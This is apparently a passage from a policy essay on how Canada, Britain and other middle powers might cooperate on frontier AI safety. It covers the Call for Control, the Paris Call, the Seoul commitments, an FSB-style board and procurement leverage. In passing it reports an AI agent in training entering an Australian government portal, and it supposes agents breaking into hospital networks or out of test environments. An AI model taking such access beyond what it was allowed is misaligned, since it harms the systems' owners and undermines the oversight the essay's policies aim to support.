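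A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Military contacts have improved since then. Officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

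Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips and on renting them through data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, which also runs the dialogue with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. On 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry complained about the new limits and about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

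### The choice for Ottawa, Brussels and London

A British official could make a strong case for leaving China out of cooperation on AI safety. The UK institute depends on Washington's goodwill for access to unreleased American models, and nothing Beijing offers is worth as much to a testing body. Chinese laboratories and institutes also answer to a government that can suppress bad news, so a report from them that no incident occurred would be weak evidence. And the institute can learn a lot about Chinese models by downloading them.

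The argument for contact with China depends on information that can't be downloaded, such as warnings about incidents. Suppose an agent in training in Hangzhou enters a Canadian hospital's network, as OpenAI's prototype entered the Australian portal. OpenAI at least sent an email, but a Chinese developer might not know whom to write to, or might fear punishment at home for writing. The hotline won't necessarily help Canada, because nothing published about it requires Washington to pass on what it learns. American officials are themselves discussing incidents and test methods with Beijing, so they would find it hard to call Canadians disloyal for doing the same.

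US officials might object anyway. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in December that Washington was not forcing countries in the Indo-Pacific into an "existential choice" between the United States and China. But he was talking about the military balance, and an official in charge of chip exports might take a different view. Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a new treaty organisation that included China would meet far more resistance than a telephone contact.

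Most allied governments have worked a little with both China and Washington. The UK invited China to Bletchley, and France signed a declaration on AI governance with China in May 2024 and then joined the Network that November. Prime Minister Carney named the United States, China, France and Canada as leading AI powers that "must join forces" on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. His officials also work with Washington against Chinese influence in international bodies. The EU and the United States have restarted their talks about China after more than two years. The published summary, in Shorouk News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*, covers economic security and foreign policy but doesn't mention AI.

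A narrow arrangement would avoid most of the dilemma. China's national computer emergency team also belongs to FIRST, so a route for unclassified warnings already exists. Canada could propose that the teams add a category for AI agents, agree on the few facts a first message should contain, and each name a person who can take a call at night. It should show Washington the text beforehand and leave out anything learned from American models. If Beijing never used the line, Canada would have lost very little, and its hospitals would still have someone to call when an unexplained agent appeared from a Chinese address.

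## Political agreements and three ways to work with Washington

A national response team can exchange phone numbers with its Chinese counterpart without the prime minister's approval, but it can't promise that companies will open their models to outside testers or that parliament will change the law. Heads of government made promises of this kind twice in the autumn of 2026, in non-binding texts that the United States did not sign.

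### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The signatories include representatives of five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Japan and South Korea were also missing.

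The signatories call for:

- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

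Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, because only a legislature can make a test mandatory. Many of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law. Albanese's government announced one 50 days later, but Carney's does not appear to have done so for frontier models.

The institution is the most ambitious idea and the vaguest. The leaders did not say which abilities should trigger a meeting. Suppose the trigger were an agent's ability to take over a well-defended company network in half of its attempts. Someone would have to test an unreleased model, probably an American one, and the score would depend on the tools and the amount of text the tester allowed. Governments would not often meet in New York over disputed scores, so the institution would need access to unreleased models and agreed test methods before it could do its main job.

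UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the idea on the day of the launch (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). Trump used his own UN speech the next day to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' call but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

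### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents building safe, useful and widely available AI as a shared responsibility.

The Canadian Prime Minister's Office listed only six signatories, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* attributes the same list to the Élysée. Global News also named Japan among the first governments to endorse the text, but Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that his government had stayed out because it was still considering its response and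 did not want to prejudge any particular approach (ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026)).

Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations, including LawZero, also signed. BetaKit pointed out that Google and Meta did not. xAI is not on the list either.

Three of the eight foreign leaders at Macron's meeting, those of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, did not sign, although Macron claimed afterwards to have obtained commitments "from everyone" in a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD also took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). dpa-AFX found no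 official EU representative on the list of participants. That is strange for a meeting about testing and incident reporting, because the EU already has laws on both.

The signatories made three broad commitments: to create a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to share information and early warnings. They want the framework to build on the Network's work and to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. ABC Color's account of the Élysée communiqué is detailed enough that an outsider could use it to check whether the signatories keep these commitments.

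| Promise | Made by | What would show that they kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, in one public repository | All signatories | The repository contains results for each company's newest model |
| Strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents | All signatories | Later disclosures show only a few days between discovery and the first notice |
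| Help qualified independent experts to evaluate advanced models | Developers | The company names the testers and describes their access |
| Set up ways to interrupt a model's operation | Developers | An outsider watches a drill |
| Provide confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | An employee can use one without losing their job |
| Clarify liability for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | A law or agreement states who has to pay |

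Mistral and Cohere can fulfil only part of the shutdown promise, because they can't switch off downloaded copies of their open-weight models.

The repository is the promise most likely to help a small institute, which could look up how Anthropic's and Mistral's models did on the same test without running it. It would need a common format, and the Network's guidance already lists what evaluators should record. The signatories also have to settle who decides which results are too sensitive to include. An institute that has seen the full report should decide, because companies would be most likely to leave out their own worst results.

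Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the Élysée's communiqué. The repository does not appear to have opened since, and no seventh government appears to have signed. The participants also agreed to study a "special mechanism" for international cooperation, a term broad enough to cover almost any arrangement.

### The G7, the UN and the G20

Before the G7 summit in Evian in June, Carney and Macron agreed to ensure "robust coordination on AI safety", according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked only for an assessment of the financial and economic effects of frontier models, and several delegations were seeking exemptions from the export directive against Anthropic.

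In September Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI. Solomon, his AI minister, then met his counterparts to discuss it. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to its proposed rules for chatbots and its funding for Yoshua Bengio's research (Karadeglija). Canada does not appear to have published a design for the board.

The UN has a scientific panel and a diplomatic forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's first thematic brief, released on the day of the Call for Control, covers AI safety and the risks of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The General Assembly scheduled meetings of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can test models or make rules. They are useful mainly to the many countries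 outside the Network, which otherwise learn about frontier models from the companies that sell them.

In 2027, the UK will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. That may be one reason Britain has signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, although the government has not said so.

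Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should benefit. Burnham has also offered other countries the UK institute's expertise.

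The institute had told Burnham in a letter that existing safety techniques "have significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit, which is on 27 and 28 November 2027 according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, models will be able to complete tasks about eight times as long by the summit as in November 2026.

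The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, says Burnham is expected to avoid any big move there and start private talks instead. It adds that he will need approval from both Washington and Beijing, though one person familiar with the discussions spoke of "a coalition of the willing".

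The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the other members adopted a declaration anyway. Trump then excluded South Africa from the American-hosted meetings of 2026. Britain can probably get a G20 text adopted without the United States, but it should expect retaliation.

### What became of the Seoul promises

Critics of the Paris Call say that voluntary promises do nothing. The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 are a fair test of that claim, because enough time has passed to check them and one had a deadline. CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* recounts that sixteen organisations agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit. That summit took place in Paris in February 2025.

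METR's list from March 2025 includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. It omits IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Three of the ten (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published a framework before they signed, so the promise can have prompted at most seven of the thirteen other signatories to publish one. Most of those seven frameworks came out in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline had some effect.

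The companies also made promises that were harder to keep than the promise to publish. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, though Cohere set none for weapons, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders cannot easily check this last promise, because the only evidence that a company had kept it would be a model it never released.

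They also promised to be open about their safety work. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking this promise, an accusation Google disputed.

The governments did worse than the companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* covers the ministers' statement from the same summit, which listed criteria for judging frontier risks. The ministers were supposed to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds, and the institutes' guidance of July 2026 still has none.

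Voluntary texts have therefore had some effect. A promise to publish a particular document by a particular date, which anyone could check, led about half of the remaining companies to act, while vaguer promises achieved much less. California then legally required the largest developers to publish a framework, and that law would have been harder to pass if most of them had not already written one.

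The Paris Call resembles the vaguer agreements. Its signatories could easily improve it by setting a date for the repository, such as the start of the Manchester summit, and publishing a list of the companies whose results are in it.

### A board without a treaty

Carney's phrase "technology stability" recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created the FSB in London in April 2009, when Gordon Brown was prime minister. Politico's sources say Burnham hopes to repeat Brown's success. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies, including the United States and China. It has a small secretariat in Basel and works by consensus. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations.

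It still changes national law, as its work on very large banks shows. After 2008, governments wanted these banks to be able to fail without taxpayers rescuing them.

1. In 2011 the FSB published a list of 29 banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It has updated the list every year since.
2. In 2015 it set a standard for how much money such a bank must be able to lose before anyone else has to pay. The minimum was 16% of the bank's risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. A bank with $1 trillion of these assets needs $180 billion.
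3. Members wrote the standard into their own rules. The US Federal Reserve did so in 2016 and the EU in 2019, with differences to suit their own banks.
4. The FSB published reviews of who had done what.

This worked largely because the participants also wrote or enforced the rules in their own countries. Banks that trade across borders also need licences from several of these regulators, so they had a reason to comply with a text that nobody could enforce in court.

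A technology stability board would have weaker members than the FSB. Of the testing bodies in the Network, only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to do anything. If Canada and Australia sent their institutes, the institutes could agree on a standard but could only ask companies to follow it. Governments should send officials who can draft or enforce rules and have the institutes advise them, much as the FSB leaves technical work to specialist committees.

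Speed is a bigger problem. Eleven years passed between the first list of banks and the full loss-absorbing requirement. When Credit Suisse, which was on the list, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to UBS instead of using the plan they had prepared. An AI board could copy the list and the published reviews, which the FSB produced fairly quickly. A list of the developers and models that need the closest attention, updated every few months, would not require a treaty or agreement about what to do with them.

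### Design one: the US leads and allies join

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the G7 leaders at Evian to let the United States lead, with allies joining. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. American companies build the strongest models, and the US government can cut off foreign access to them.
2. These companies will tell the most to the government that can give them orders.
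3. Allies gain more from early access and early warnings than from separate rules.
4. Allies should therefore adopt American standards and ask for a formal place in the American system.

Both men would benefit from having one set of rules to follow, but the first two premises are largely true anyway.

This design requires more from Washington than the others do. US officials have to treat allied institutes as trusted partners, admit Cohere and Mistral to the meetings about the White House Accord, and pass on test results and incident reports. Trump's speech at the UN does not rule this out, because a club led by the United States is hardly a "globalist scheme". Bessent's presence at Macron's meeting suggests that the administration wants to follow these discussions, even if it does not want to sign anything.

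If Washington refuses, allies will have to go back to asking for access case by case, as the UK did in October. They will be worse off than before if they delayed their own laws while waiting.

The leader can change the terms whenever it likes, as the June directive showed. Defenders of the design can answer that allies run this risk whether or not they join, because it comes from where the companies are located. That is right about access, but it doesn't support the third premise. Australia can ask for American warnings and also pass its own law. An ally should join on those terms and decline if Washington requires members to have no domestic rules.

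### Design two: separate rules, common tools

In the second design, governments do not try to agree on regulation at all:

1. Governments disagree about how much risk to accept, and will go on disagreeing.
2. The same test result or incident report can be useful to governments that would respond to it differently.
3. American companies would rather fill in one form than five, so Washington has little reason to object.
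4. Governments should therefore keep their own laws and share tests, forms and contact points.

Most of the cooperation that works, including the Network's guidance and the bilateral memoranda, already follows this pattern. It requires only that the US government tolerate it and that the US centre stay in the Network.

If Washington withdrew even that, the others could carry on. In January 2025 the Federal Reserve left an international network of central banks that studies climate risk, and the remaining members, well over a hundred, kept working. The AI Network would miss American expertise more than the climate network did, and its members could lose early access to closed models. They could still test open-weight models and anything on sale, and warn each other.

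A serious weakness of this design is that it includes no way to stop a release. Even if ten institutes agreed that a model was dangerous, its developer could still release it. The third premise also depends on the forms remaining harmless. If the AI Office used a shared test result to take an American model off the European market, Washington might object to the test itself.

A common finding helps anyone who already has the power to act on it. The AI Office could restrict the model, Australia's planned regulator could fine the developer, and a hospital could cancel its contract. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss a result from three institutes than from one. But this helps only if some governments have laws to apply, so the design can supplement regulation but not replace it. The institutes can reduce the risk of an adverse reaction from Washington by publishing results without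 recommending what anyone should do about them.

### Design three: a bloc that sets terms

In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Carney argued that a middle power that negotiates alone with a much stronger country negotiates from weakness. Applied to AI, his point leads to a bolder plan:

1. Middle powers together buy more than American developers can afford to lose.
2. They would keep to a common position under American pressure.
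3. Developers would accept common terms to stay in these markets, and Washington would let them.
4. Middle powers should therefore make independent testing and incident reporting conditions of sale.

The bloc needs Washington only to refrain from acting against it. If Washington does act against it, the second premise is doubtful. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later.

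Supporters of a bloc can argue that this is what happens to a country on its own, and that the United States could not break off talks with everyone at once. But no such bloc exists yet. Only five governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, and they gave up nothing by signing. Japan and Britain signed neither. One of Politico's anonymous sources said that a British-led deal would be "a huge victory for the middle powers", but that deal still needs American approval.

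Some researchers want middle powers to develop their own advanced AI as well as bargain. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Bengio wrote with institutes in Canada and four European countries, urges them to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). A bloc with a strong model of its own could credibly threaten to exclude an American developer, because its hospitals and companies would have an alternative.

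The plan would take years, though, and Mistral's best model was still well behind the American leaders in the autumn of 2026. A multinational laboratory would also add another developer near the frontier, and it too could have accidents. Its founders would have to let outsiders test its models on the same terms they demand from OpenAI.

### What the bloc could withhold

The EU, the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Singapore had a combined economy of about $33 trillion in 2024, compared with $29 trillion for the United States. Companies respond to the threat of exclusion from these markets. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and restored service within a month.

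Meta reacted differently in 2024 and withheld its new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Unlike the Italian demands, which were clear and easy to meet, the EU's seemed to Meta unclear and hard to meet.

A developer that earned $15 billion a year in the bloc would comply if testing and reporting there cost it $200 million. If it had to delay every model by six months, it might launch elsewhere first and let European customers complain to their governments. If Washington forbade it to comply, the size of the market would no longer determine whether it did.

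Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. German mirrors and Japanese tools are also hard to replace. In theory, this equipment is the bloc's strongest source of leverage, since no American company could train its next model without new chips.

The Dutch government's control over exports of ASML's chipmaking machines is close to unusable in practice as a way to press American AI companies on safety. The machines already in Taiwan would keep running for some time without new deliveries. ASML gets its light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and American export rules can cover foreign machines that contain American technology. The Dutch government has so far used its control to support American policy, restricting ASML's sales to China largely at Washington's urging. A ban would also hurt Mistral, which trains on Nvidia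 chips. Companies in Silicon Valley would not believe a Dutch threat to halt the world's chip supply because one of them had failed to provide a test report.

American developers need electricity faster than they can get it at home, and Canada and Norway have plenty of hydropower. In July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 230-megawatt data centre in northern Norway. They planned for 100,000 chips, and the site's power would be enough for about 115,000 at roughly 2 kilowatts each.

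A country hosting a data centre can set conditions before construction starts, while the developer still needs a permit. Norway, for example, could require the operator to log AI agents' actions and report when one breaks out of a test environment. But if Norway requires inspections and the UAE doesn't, a developer may build its next data centre in the UAE, so the host countries would have to agree on conditions first. Norway and the UAE could start from the Call for Control, which both have signed.

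Cutting off electricity that Americans already use could provoke retaliation. Ontario put a 25% surcharge on its power exports to three US states on 10 March 2025. Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and the province suspended the surcharge the next day.

Canada, Britain and France train many of the people who build frontier models. As democracies, they can't order these researchers to come home, but they can compete for them, and the $100,000 fee that Trump imposed on new H-1B work visas in September 2025 made that easier. An institute or LawZero gains more from hiring a few good engineers than the bloc would from threatening to withhold thousands.

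Britain has an unusual advantage because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law on testing would apply directly to a company that trains frontier models in Britain. Google could move some of the work abroad, but the move would take time and Google would lose employees who prefer London.

**Public purchasing.** Public bodies in the EU spend about 14% of GDP on goods and services. If the whole bloc spends at that rate, the total is about $4.6 trillion a year. If just 0.5% of that went on AI, it would be $23 billion, enough for AI developers to want the business.

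Governments can put the same safety clause in their contracts with developers without a treaty, and often without a new law. The clause could require a developer to provide its independent test reports and keep a contact on call. It could also require a warning within 72 hours of the developer discovering that one of its agents has entered any public system in a participating country, whether or not the system's owner is a customer.

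The same clause should apply to Cohere and Mistral, partly because trade rules limit discrimination between suppliers and partly because their agents can also break into computer systems. Washington would have trouble calling this foreign regulation, since any customer may decide what to buy. A developer that broke the clause would lose one contract rather than access to a whole continent's market, so a government might actually carry out the threat. OpenAI took 29 days to report the breach of the Medicare statistics portal. If Australia had had such a contract with the company in August 2026, the limit would have been three days.
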